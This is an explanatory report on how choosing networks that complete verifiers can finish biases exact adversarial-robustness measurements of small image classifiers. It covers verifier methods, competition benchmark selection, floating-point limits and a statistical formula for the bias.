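# Selection bias in exact robustness measurements of small neural networks

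## What is an exact robustness measurement, and why do so few networks get one?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Modern image classifiers are neural networks. Someone can make such a network misclassify a picture by changing it very slightly, often by less than a person would notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. They call a network robust on a given picture if no change within a stated limit makes the network misclassify it.

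One way to measure a network's robustness is to attack it by searching for adversarial examples and counting how often the search succeeds. But when a search fails, a better one might still succeed. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always either proves that an input has no adversarial example or finds one, so its answer is exact. Few networks have exact answers, and most of those that do are small classifiers for the standard image datasets MNIST (28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

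### The quantities

Most of the networks in this field are ReLU networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get a number z. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

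The radius, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ε = 0.1 an attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. An adversarial example is any input within ε of the original that the network misclassifies. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the question as a minimisation. They define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and seek its smallest value over all allowed inputs. If that minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust on the original input.

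A toy network makes this concrete. It has a single number x as input and two hidden units, and its margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1. (This x is not a pixel, so it may be negative.) With ε = 0.8, x can lie anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so the margin is 1 − |x|. It never falls below 0.2 in this range, so the network is robust at this radius. The critical ε is the largest radius within which no adversarial example exists. Here it is 1, because the two scores tie at a distance of exactly 1 and the rival class wins beyond it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that one can find the critical ε for a real image by running a verifier repeatedly and halving the range of candidate radii each time.

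For a whole test set, the figure of interest is usually the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Two easier figures enclose it. Proved accuracy is the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust within its time limit. Each of those inputs really is robust, so proved accuracy cannot exceed the true figure. Attacked accuracy is the share that survives a particular attack. Every robust input survives every attack, so attacked accuracy cannot fall below the true figure. Hence

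proved accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy,

and the measurement is exact when a verifier has settled every input.

Tjeng and colleagues report both outcomes on MNIST, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. On one convolutional network at ε = 0.1, their verifier proved 92.79% of test images robust and found adversarial examples for 4.21%, so the true robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%. On a network with two layers of 200 units, it settled every image, and the exact robust accuracy was 90.26%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, gave 90.97% for that second network, which is 0.7 points too high. The gap was much larger for another network at ε = 0.4, where accuracy under PGD was 60.78% and the exact figure was 51.02%.

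### How a complete verifier reaches an answer

A verifier starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. In the toy network at ε = 0.8, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.8. Subtracting the largest value of each term from 1 gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. This negative bound doesn't prove the network robust, but it doesn't prove the network vulnerable either, because x would have to be 0.8 and −0.8 at once to produce a margin of −0.6.

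An incomplete verifier is a faster program that may have to stop at such a point and return "unknown". These interval bounds alone prove the toy network robust only for radii below 0.5, half its critical ε. Real networks show similar losses. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best radius that incomplete verifiers could guarantee was on average less than half the true one.

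The bounds are still useful because they show which units matter. If a unit's sum stays positive over all allowed inputs, the unit is always on and passes its sum along. If the sum stays negative, the unit always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable and behaves like a linear function, which is easy to reason about. A ReLU is unstable if its sum can have either sign. Stability depends on the input and the radius as well as the weights. Around x = 0, both toy units are unstable at any radius. Around x = 0.5 with ε = 0.3, x runs from 0.2 to 0.8, both units are stable, and interval bounds alone give the correct minimum of 0.2.

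For each unstable unit the verifier must allow for both cases. Tjeng and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole values. Suppose the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output y. They add one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

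If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the unit is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the unit is on. A general-purpose solver can then search for an input that makes the margin negative. Tight values of l and u are essential for speed. When the researchers replaced them with a single symmetric bound, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

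The solver uses branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes most complete verifiers as forms of this method and illustrates it with a toy network shaped much like this one. The solver splits the problem into parts, either by dividing up the inputs or by fixing an unstable unit on or off, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each part. A part whose bound is positive cannot contain an adversarial example, so the solver discards it. It then splits the remaining parts again.

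In the toy network, one split on the sign of x is enough to finish the proof. When x is between 0 and 0.8, the second unit is off and the margin is 1 − x, which is at least 0.2. When x is between −0.8 and 0, the first unit is off and the margin is 1 + x, which is also at least 0.2, so both parts are safe. If the radius were 1.2, the same split would give a lower bound of −0.2, reached at x = 1.2, which is an adversarial example.

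A good solver would not need the split here. It first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that computers solve quickly. For the toy network, the inequalities then give ReLU(x) ≤ (0.8 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (0.8 − x)/2. The sum is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. In deeper networks the relaxed problem is usually too loose to settle the question, so the solver has to split. The winner of the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, still works in roughly this way. It combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound, and adds a mixed-integer program for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

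### What "exact" leaves out

These proofs usually concern a network that calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision, but deployed networks round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes to 2020. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network that exploits this effect. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier declared it robust in every configuration they tried, although adversarial examples exist. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted hidden switches in networks that react to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed some of the switches.

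Those networks were designed as traps, and the evidence from networks that nobody has tampered with is milder. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and dimmed test images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust. They then searched for inputs that the running network would still misclassify, and found them in 82 of 320 cases. That rate is for images at the limit of what the verifier can prove, and few ordinary test images are so close to it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran a search on ordinary test images, using three networks with unaltered weights, and refuted no certificates at the usual radii. The certificates came from an earlier program by Tobler and colleagues, which assumes real-number arithmetic.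 That program is an incomplete verifier and overestimates how sensitive a network is, which leaves some margin for error in its proofs. A complete verifier leaves no such margin, so it may fare a little worse.

Ladner and colleagues report that an input extremely close to the boundary can count as an adversarial example in one implementation of a network but not in another. The competition now checks every submitted example in a fixed software environment. Analysing the code that runs would be better, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the tools for doing this scale poorly to large networks.

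Quantisation is a more serious problem. It converts a network's numbers to short integers, often of 8 bits, so that the network can run on phones and embedded chips. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner trained an MNIST network of 890 neurons and verified several quantised versions at the level of individual bits. They compared the results with exact verdicts for the real-valued original on 244 test images. The original's verdict was wrong for the quantised version on 28.3% of images at 6 bits, 3.3% at 8 bits and 0.8% at 10 bits. Some images were robust only in the original, and others only in a quantised version. Adding bits sometimes removed robustness, as some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

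So rounding probably changes a test-set figure very little for an ordinary 32-bit network. But if a network is heavily quantised before use, a proof about the original doesn't cover the quantised version.

### Why the search often fails to finish

If k units are unstable, there are 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The toy network has four combinations, and a network with 100 unstable units has more than 10³⁰. Branch and bound discards most combinations in large blocks, but it is not guaranteed to.

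Theory gives good reason to think that no method can always avoid this. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that finding an input that violates a specification is NP-complete, repairing gaps in a well-known proof from 2017. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving the problem would give a fast method for every other problem with that property. Here the proposed solution can be a list of which units are on. Given the list, every equation in the network is linear, and a computer can quickly tell whether there is an input that fits it and violates the specification. All known methods for finding the right list take exponential time in the worst case. Proving robustness means showing that every possible list fails.

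Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four units wide. Approximation is also hard in general. Li and colleagues cite a result that no fast verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the critical ε unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Adding a little random noise to the weights is not a general remedy either, so the hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian (2026) shows this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, under a standard assumption about what randomised algorithms can do.

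All of these theorems are about the worst network that someone could construct. Soltanalian says explicitly that the result does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Since a stable ReLU behaves like a linear unit, the difficulty of a real case should depend more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues' measurements on MNIST at ε = 0.1 largely support this. Some of their networks were trained on adversarial examples found by PGD (adversarial training), and others using computed bounds on the worst case (certified training).

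| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, with a different kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The verifier took almost seven times as long per image on the network with 500 units as on the one with 48,064, and it still left about 16% of the smaller network's test images unsettled. The number of unstable units does not explain the difference, because it is nearly the same in both networks. Another factor is how many of the nine rival classes the verifier can rule out from the bounds alone, which is nearly seven for the larger network and none for the smaller one.

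The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, task and radius but were trained differently, and the verifier took nearly forty times as long on one as on the other. It settled every image for the network that was quicker to verify, typically without splitting the problem, but ran out of time on 3% of images for the slower one. A researcher who wants exact answers therefore has a strong reason to choose or build a network like the quicker one.

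In this report, a network is verifiable if a complete verifier finishes on most inputs within a practical time limit, and ordinary if its designers chose its size, architecture and training without regard to verification. Exact results come from verifiable networks, but most networks in use are ordinary. If the properties that let a verifier finish also affect how robust a network is or how it fails, then applying conclusions about verifiable networks to ordinary ones introduces selection bias, the error that arises when the cases we can measure differ systematically from the cases we want to know about. The networks that get exact results are not a random sample of those in use, and it is an open question how much of what researchers have proved about them holds for the rest.

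## Which networks have been measured exactly, and who chose them?

In 2017 complete verifiers could handle only tiny networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, one of the first such verifiers, on an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. Within about two years Tjeng and colleagues had measured a network with more than 100,000 hidden units. Almost all of that growth came from networks whose training made them easier to verify. For other networks the size limit has stayed much lower and is hard to express as a number of units or parameters.

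### From 40 hidden units to 107,496

The smallest networks that Tjeng and colleagues measured had two or three layers of 20 units and were trained in the ordinary way. For 100 MNIST images, their verifier found the exact smallest change that would make the network assign each image to a chosen wrong class, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The table compares these networks with some of the larger ones. "Accuracy" is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and "unsettled" is the share on which the verifier ran out of time.

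| Network | Training | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2–3 layers of 20 units | Ordinary | Critical ε sought | 40–60 | Not given | Not given | None of 100 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 units | Adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 (14%) | 96.0% | None |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 (3.6%) | 73.9% | None |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Certified | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 (1.2%) | 88.8% | 0.07% |
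| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 (5.9%) | 60.9% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 (1.8%) | 27.1% | 0.31% |

The famous network in the last row is a residual network, which is a convolutional network in which some connections skip over layers. It has 107,496 ReLUs, but fewer than 2% of them were unstable on a typical image, and the verifier needed only 15 seconds per image on average. However, the network classifies just 27% of unaltered images correctly. An image that it already gets wrong cannot be robust and needs no proof, so only about a quarter of the test set required the hard part of verification. The verifier left about 1.1% of those images unsettled, which is still very low. The network's true robust accuracy lies between 22.40% and 22.71%, so few people would want to deploy it.

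Most of the certified networks came from the researchers who had developed certified training. Even the adversarially trained ones were slightly unusual, because their training included an extra penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Tjeng and colleagues suggest this kind of penalty elsewhere in the paper as a way to make networks easier to verify. Their verifier had run out of time for 16% of images on a one-layer network of 500 units. When they set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero, that share fell to 3%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

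Whether a network is verifiable also depends on the radius and the solver. For the small MNIST network with certified training at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable units jumps as soon as the radius passes 0.102. At ε = 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi settled every test image for this network, but the free solver GLPK timed out on almost 4%.

### Where the limit stood around 2022

In their survey, Li and colleagues estimate that complete verification can handle about 10⁵ units in networks trained to favour certification, and about 10⁴ units in roughly six layers in others. They list CIFAR-10 as the largest dataset that complete verifiers had reached. Incomplete verifiers had reached Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel pictures. Only methods with probabilistic guarantees, which certify a version of the network smoothed with random noise, had reached the full-sized ImageNet.

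Results from 2022 fit this estimate fairly well. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) compared several verifiers, including their own new one, on established test networks and three new residual networks. The table gives the best proved accuracy any verifier reached. The unsettled share is the gap between proved accuracy and accuracy under attack.

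| Network | Training | Radius | ReLUs | Accuracy | Proved | Attacked | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | Ordinary | 0.12 | 3,604 | 98.0% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 0 |
| MNIST ConvBig | Certified | 0.3 | 34,688 | 92.9% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Certified | 0.18 | 88,500 | 97.7% | 19.2% | 37.3% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Adversarial | 2/255 | 4,852 | 63.0% | 47.2% | 48.1% | 0.9% |
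| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | Adversarial | 2/255 | 62,464 | 63.1% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | Adversarial, stronger | 1/255 | 10,340 | 79% | 67% | 71% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | Adversarial, weaker | 1/255 | 10,340 | 84% | 55% | 75% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | Adversarial, weaker | 1/255 | 11,364 | 83% | 23% | 70% | 47% |

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture but were trained against attacks of different strength. The attack took 8 steps within a radius of 4/255 for A, and 20 steps within 8/255 for B. Training against the weaker attack produced a more accurate network but left five times as many images unsettled. ResNet8-A has one more block of layers than ResNet6-A, which adds only about a thousand ReLUs, and nearly half of its images could not be settled by any verifier. ConvBig for CIFAR-10 has more than five times as many units as ResNet8-A but is far easier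 to verify, even at twice the radius. It is also 20 points less accurate. The three residual networks were tested on only 100 images each because the runs took so long, so the percentages are rough.

ConvSmall for MNIST, at the top of the table, is an exception because it had ordinary training. Its robust accuracy has still been measured exactly on the first 1,000 test images, so a network doesn't have to be trained for robustness to be verifiable, at least if it is small and its task is easy.

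### The limit in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2026 seem at first to have moved the limit by orders of magnitude. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) tested a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans aircraft logistics for Airbus. It assigns jigs, the frames that hold aircraft parts, to flights and racks. They used ten planning problems and let the inputs vary by up to 5% (ε = 0.05). Attacks found counterexamples for six problems, and computed bounds proved the model robust on the other four. Each problem took 2.6 seconds on average.

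The program attacks first and computes bounds if the attack fails, but the paper describes no step that would split an undecided problem into parts. The method is therefore incomplete in the usual sense, though it happened to reach a verdict on all ten inputs. Ten inputs are also too few to estimate robust accuracy, and some of the paper's other figures should be treated with caution. For an MNIST network with certified training, proved accuracy rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. An image that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01, and bounds normally tighten as the radius shrinks, so proved accuracy should fall as the radius grows. The paper also reports a peak memory of 380 MB for the logistics model, but the model's weights alone would take up about 420 MB in standard 32-bit form.

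A verifier's data usually has to fit into the memory of one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divide the data between two. One of their methods halved the memory per processor for a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 units. Another saved 34–39% of memory on wide networks without changing the bounds. But the program only computed bounds in these experiments, so the results are little evidence of what a complete verifier can settle.

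The paper includes one finished proof from a complete verifier on a large convolutional network. It concerns a single property of a residual network for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The paper does not state the radius. The initial bounds were enough to prove the property, so the verifier never had to split the problem. A single processor reached the same verdict with slightly less memory. On a smaller network for the same dataset, the researchers stopped the search after five rounds and 130 subproblems without a verdict. The proof is exact for its one input, but these runs do not give a robust accuracy for either network.

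Other developers have turned to weaker guarantees for large networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a second mode to the group's tool that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. The group uses this mode for networks that mark regions in lung X-rays, where exact methods fail.

Complete verifiers now attempt bigger networks, one input at a time, but none of this work replaces the older estimate with a larger number of units. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and a CIFAR-100 network almost identical in layout to ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Both are old designs, and a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools can reach a definite answer about it.

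The gap is wider for newer architectures. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest model in the original work on vision transformers had 12 layers, 12 heads and 86 million parameters. The networks best known for robustness are also much larger than those with exact results. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by attacked accuracy, the leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2024 had hundreds of millions of parameters. Nobody knows exactly how far these scores exceed the true robust accuracy.

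### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

A parameter is a weight or constant learned during training. A network can have many parameters but few unstable units, because the number of unstable units also depends on what is allowed to change in the input.

The competition's benchmarks show that a network with many parameters can still be relatively easy to verify. One set contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional input range into pieces so small that every unit in each piece is stable or nearly so, which nobody can do with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture. For VGG-16, the test cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The network has 138 million parameters, but a one-pixel change is likely to make very few of its units unstable.

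Parameter count does not predict memory use either. The winning verifier stores adjustable numbers for each unit to tighten its bounds, with a separate set for every subproblem it handles in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 units, at a radius of 0.05. The weights took up about 1.5 MB and the adjustable numbers about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory on this network.

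A claim about scale is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation radius, the number of inputs that may change, the number of unstable units and the share of test cases the verifier settled.

### How the competition chooses its networks

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and its benchmarks are the closest thing the field has to a common standard. A benchmark is a set of related cases, each with a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the procedure, and the 2026 rules are the same in these respects:

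- Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which may not add up to more than six hours.
- The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. Those with support from at least half of the teams go into the regular track.
- Benchmarks with at least one vote go into an extended track, which the organisers also score.

In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 report lists 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 cases. The time limits add up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per case, whereas Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes. The six-hour cap also limits how many inputs a proposer can include. For a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, the proposers chose three images per network and five radii, and explained that the cap left at most eight minutes per case.

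Some proposers changed the networks themselves. One team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow "considering the difficulty of verifying ViTs", and replaced one type of layer with another. Another benchmark comes from database software in which one network selects which of several others to run next. Verifiers could not handle this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace them all. The current version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps two of its original four networks.

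Proposers also select the inputs. For the transformers, they removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example and every image that a simple bounding method could prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. This filtering makes sense for a contest because it leaves the cases in which better tools can show an advantage. But the share of cases that a tool settles on such a benchmark does not estimate anything about the network's whole test set, because the easy proofs and easy failures have been removed.

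The organisers have good reasons to want solvable cases. The competition's stated goal is to compare the scalability and speed of tools. A tool gets ten points for a correct verdict and none for a timeout, so a case that no tool can solve does not help rank them. Running the tools on rented cloud computers is also expensive, and Ladner and colleagues give this cost as a reason for publishing their evaluation software.

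Cases can also be too easy. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then an incomplete verifier. If the tool solves nearly every case in a benchmark, that benchmark is of little further use for measuring progress.

### The same networks again and again

Outside the competition, researchers mostly test verifiers on networks that other verification researchers have published. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, collected 79 of these, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Sixty came from the repository of a single verifier, ERAN. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks are simplified versions of others on the list. König wanted the collection to represent the networks that researchers generally use to evaluate verifiers.

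Of the 79 networks in the collection, 38 had standard training with no attempt at robustness, 26 had adversarial training, and about 15 had some form of certified training. Certified training produced the largest networks with exact results, but contrary to a common impression, it did not produce most of the networks in the literature.

König ran eight complete verifiers on 100 images per network, with one hour per case and default settings. At a radius of 0.012, about 3/255, the three GPU-based verifiers together settled 92% of the cases for ReLU networks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST verdicts were 2,180 proofs of robustness and 128 violations, while the CIFAR-10 verdicts were 102 proofs and 2,262 violations. A violation is usually much easier to establish than robustness, because one bad input is enough. The high settled share on CIFAR-10 therefore mainly reflects how fragile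 the networks were, and it does not show that the verifiers could prove robustness for a robust network of that size.

The type of layer also mattered. The same verifiers settled 128 of 400 cases for MNIST networks with max-pooling, a step in many image classifiers that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

### Do benchmarks, verifiers and training methods adapt to one another?

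A critic could say that researchers train networks to suit their verifiers, propose those networks as benchmarks and then tune the verifiers to them. The CIFAR-100 benchmark comes closest to this description. The team that develops α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both 2025 and 2026, proposed it, and its networks were trained using CROWN, the bounding method on which the tool builds. The same team proposed or co-proposed at least five other benchmarks in the 2026 competition. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also belonged to teams with competing tools.

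König points out that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their code and settings to them. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. König also notes that researchers have often created test networks solely to evaluate one method.

Ferrari and colleagues found a related problem in 2022. ERAN, which relies partly on mixed-integer programming, could settle all or nearly all images for two of the established MNIST networks and the smallest CIFAR-10 network, in less than 50 seconds per image on average. Newer verifiers, including the team's own, did slightly worse on these networks. The team concluded that the field should test new tools on more accurate networks trained under looser constraints. They contributed the three residual networks, on which their own verifier matched or beat every rival. That may be because it is better at hard problems, but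 the critic would predict the same result.

Other evidence weakens the charge. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, including the cases that best suited their own method. Some benchmarks come from outside the group of tool developers, including one from the aerospace company Collins and one on power grids with contributors from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 2025 the teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test cases, so they could tune to a network but not to the exact inputs. NeuralSAT, which came second that year, uses no tuning, according to its developers.

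On balance, the evidence supports a mild version of the charge of selection bias. Researchers adapt networks and tools to one another, mostly for openly stated practical reasons, and the effect is strongest among the largest networks. Tuning is probably not the main cause of the verifiers' success, since König settled a high share of cases with default settings. But that test used networks from the verification literature, so it cannot show how the same tools would perform on networks that verification researchers had no part in choosing.

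## How can selecting what a solver can finish bias a robustness result?

An exact robustness result can be correct for every case it covers and still mislead readers about the cases it leaves out. Opinion polls have the same problem when some kinds of voters are more likely to answer than others. How misleading the result can be depends on where the selection took place and which networks the conclusion is about.

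### Where selection takes place

Selection can enter a robustness result at five stages. Researchers first choose a dataset, then an architecture of a size their verifier can handle, then a training method, and these three choices determine which networks get measured. They then choose a radius, and finally the verifier finishes on some inputs and runs out of time on others.

The choice of radius can distort comparisons between networks. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) tested networks with certified training at larger radii than other networks because the former were more robust. Comparing proved accuracies between the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of the radius.

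The radius also affects how many inputs remain. *FocusBranch* (2026) tested one network of 512 units on 100 images, using a radius that limits how many pixels may change, not how much each one changes. With a radius of three pixels, 90 images had no known adversarial example, and the verifier proved all 90 robust. With six pixels, 46 had none, and the verifier proved only 29 of them (63%) robust.

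Timeouts are not random. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), which uses test cases that are robust by construction, reports that measurable features of a case help distinguish timeouts from solved cases. A timeout also does not mean that an input is vulnerable. On the one-layer network where Tjeng and colleagues left about 16% of images unsettled, an incomplete verifier proved 372 of those images robust.

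Statisticians call missing data "non-ignorable" if the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains. For example, if a verifier tends to time out on images with a large critical ε, the average critical ε over the finished images will be too low.

At this last stage, we can at least bound the error. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes timeouts from its robustness statistics. They made up 1% of cases on MNIST and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing task. Suppose that 5% of cases are unfinished and that 80% of the finished ones are robust. Then between 76% and 81% of all cases are robust, depending on how many of the unfinished ones are. But for a network on which nobody has run a verifier, we know only that the robust accuracy lies between zero and the accuracy under attack.

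### What the conclusion is about

The narrowest conclusion is about the measured network itself, and the only missing evidence is for inputs that were untested or that the verifier didn't finish. A wider conclusion is about networks with the same data, architecture and training recipe but different random starting weights. For this conclusion, one trained network is a sample of one, however many inputs the verifier settles. The widest conclusion is about ordinary networks.

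*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes similar steps in medical trials. Eligibility rules keep some patients out of a trial. Others drop out later, perhaps because of severe side effects, so the final data may describe only patients who tolerated the drug. Choosing a network that the solver can handle is like applying an eligibility rule, and a timeout is like a dropout.

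Generalizability concerns whether a result extends to a target population that includes the group studied, while transportability concerns cases where that group lies at least partly outside the target population. Extending a result from several trained copies to all networks from the same recipe is a question of generalizability. Extending it from networks with certified training to ordinary networks is a question of transportability, because networks trained for easy verification are by definition outside that population.

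### The size of the bias

Suppose a population of networks includes some that are verifiable and some that are not. Let R be a network's true robust accuracy at a fixed radius, and let V be 1 if the network is verifiable and 0 otherwise. The bias is the difference between E[R | V=1], the average of R over the verifiable networks, and E[R], its average over the whole population.

The product RV equals R for a verifiable network and 0 for any other, so its average is

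E[RV] = P(V=1) · E[R | V=1],

where P(V=1) is the share of networks that are verifiable. The covariance of R and V is positive if verifiable networks tend to be more robust than the rest and negative if they tend to be less robust. Its definition is

Cov(R,V) = E[RV] − E[R] · E[V].

Since V is always 0 or 1, E[V] is the same as P(V=1). Substituting gives

Cov(R,V) = P(V=1) · (E[R | V=1] − E[R]),

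and dividing by P(V=1) gives the bias:

E[R | V=1] − E[R] = Cov(R,V) / P(V=1).

Suppose a population has 20 verifiable networks with an average robust accuracy of 0.60 and 80 others with an average of 0.40. The average over all 100 is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.44, so averaging only the verifiable networks overstates it by 0.16. The formula gives the same result. The covariance between verifiability and robust accuracy is 0.2 × 0.60 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032, and dividing by the verifiable fraction, 0.2, gives 0.16. If the claim is about the 80 other networks alone, the error is 0.20.

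Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses the same identity for surveys and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. It is pure algebra and requires no assumption about how the selection came about. Meng also splits the bias into three factors:

bias = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between R and V, f is the share of the population that is measured, and σ is the standard deviation of R. In the example f is 0.2, so the middle factor is 2. If σ were 0.16, a correlation of 0.5 would produce the bias of 0.16. But if only 1% of networks were verifiable, the middle factor would be almost 10, and a correlation of 0.1 would produce about the same bias.

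The number of measured networks enters the formula only as a share of the population, so with 200 verifiable networks and 800 others, the bias would still be 0.16. In Meng's main example, a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005, but that was enough to make some 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Random sampling keeps this correlation close to zero by design, but other samples have no such guarantee, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out. Nobody draws networks at random and then verifies them, so measuring more networks from the usual sources would make the average more precise but no less biased.

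For real networks, the covariance is unknown because nobody has exact values of R for the networks that verifiers can't handle. Even its sign is uncertain. Training for robustness may make a network both robust and verifiable, which would raise the covariance. But the large residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had a true robust accuracy below 23%, and many networks like that would lower the covariance.

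Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework serves only one goal, estimating a population average or total, and that a biased survey can still do well at what it was designed for. This objection also holds for verification, because one exact counterexample is enough to show that an attack sometimes misses adversarial examples, even if the network is atypical.

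### Comparisons between training methods

Researchers often care less about how robust a network is than about whether one training method works better than another. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls complete verification "a faithful approach to compare the robustness levels of two networks". This holds for the cases the verifier finishes, and under some conditions the selection bias also cancels out in the comparison.

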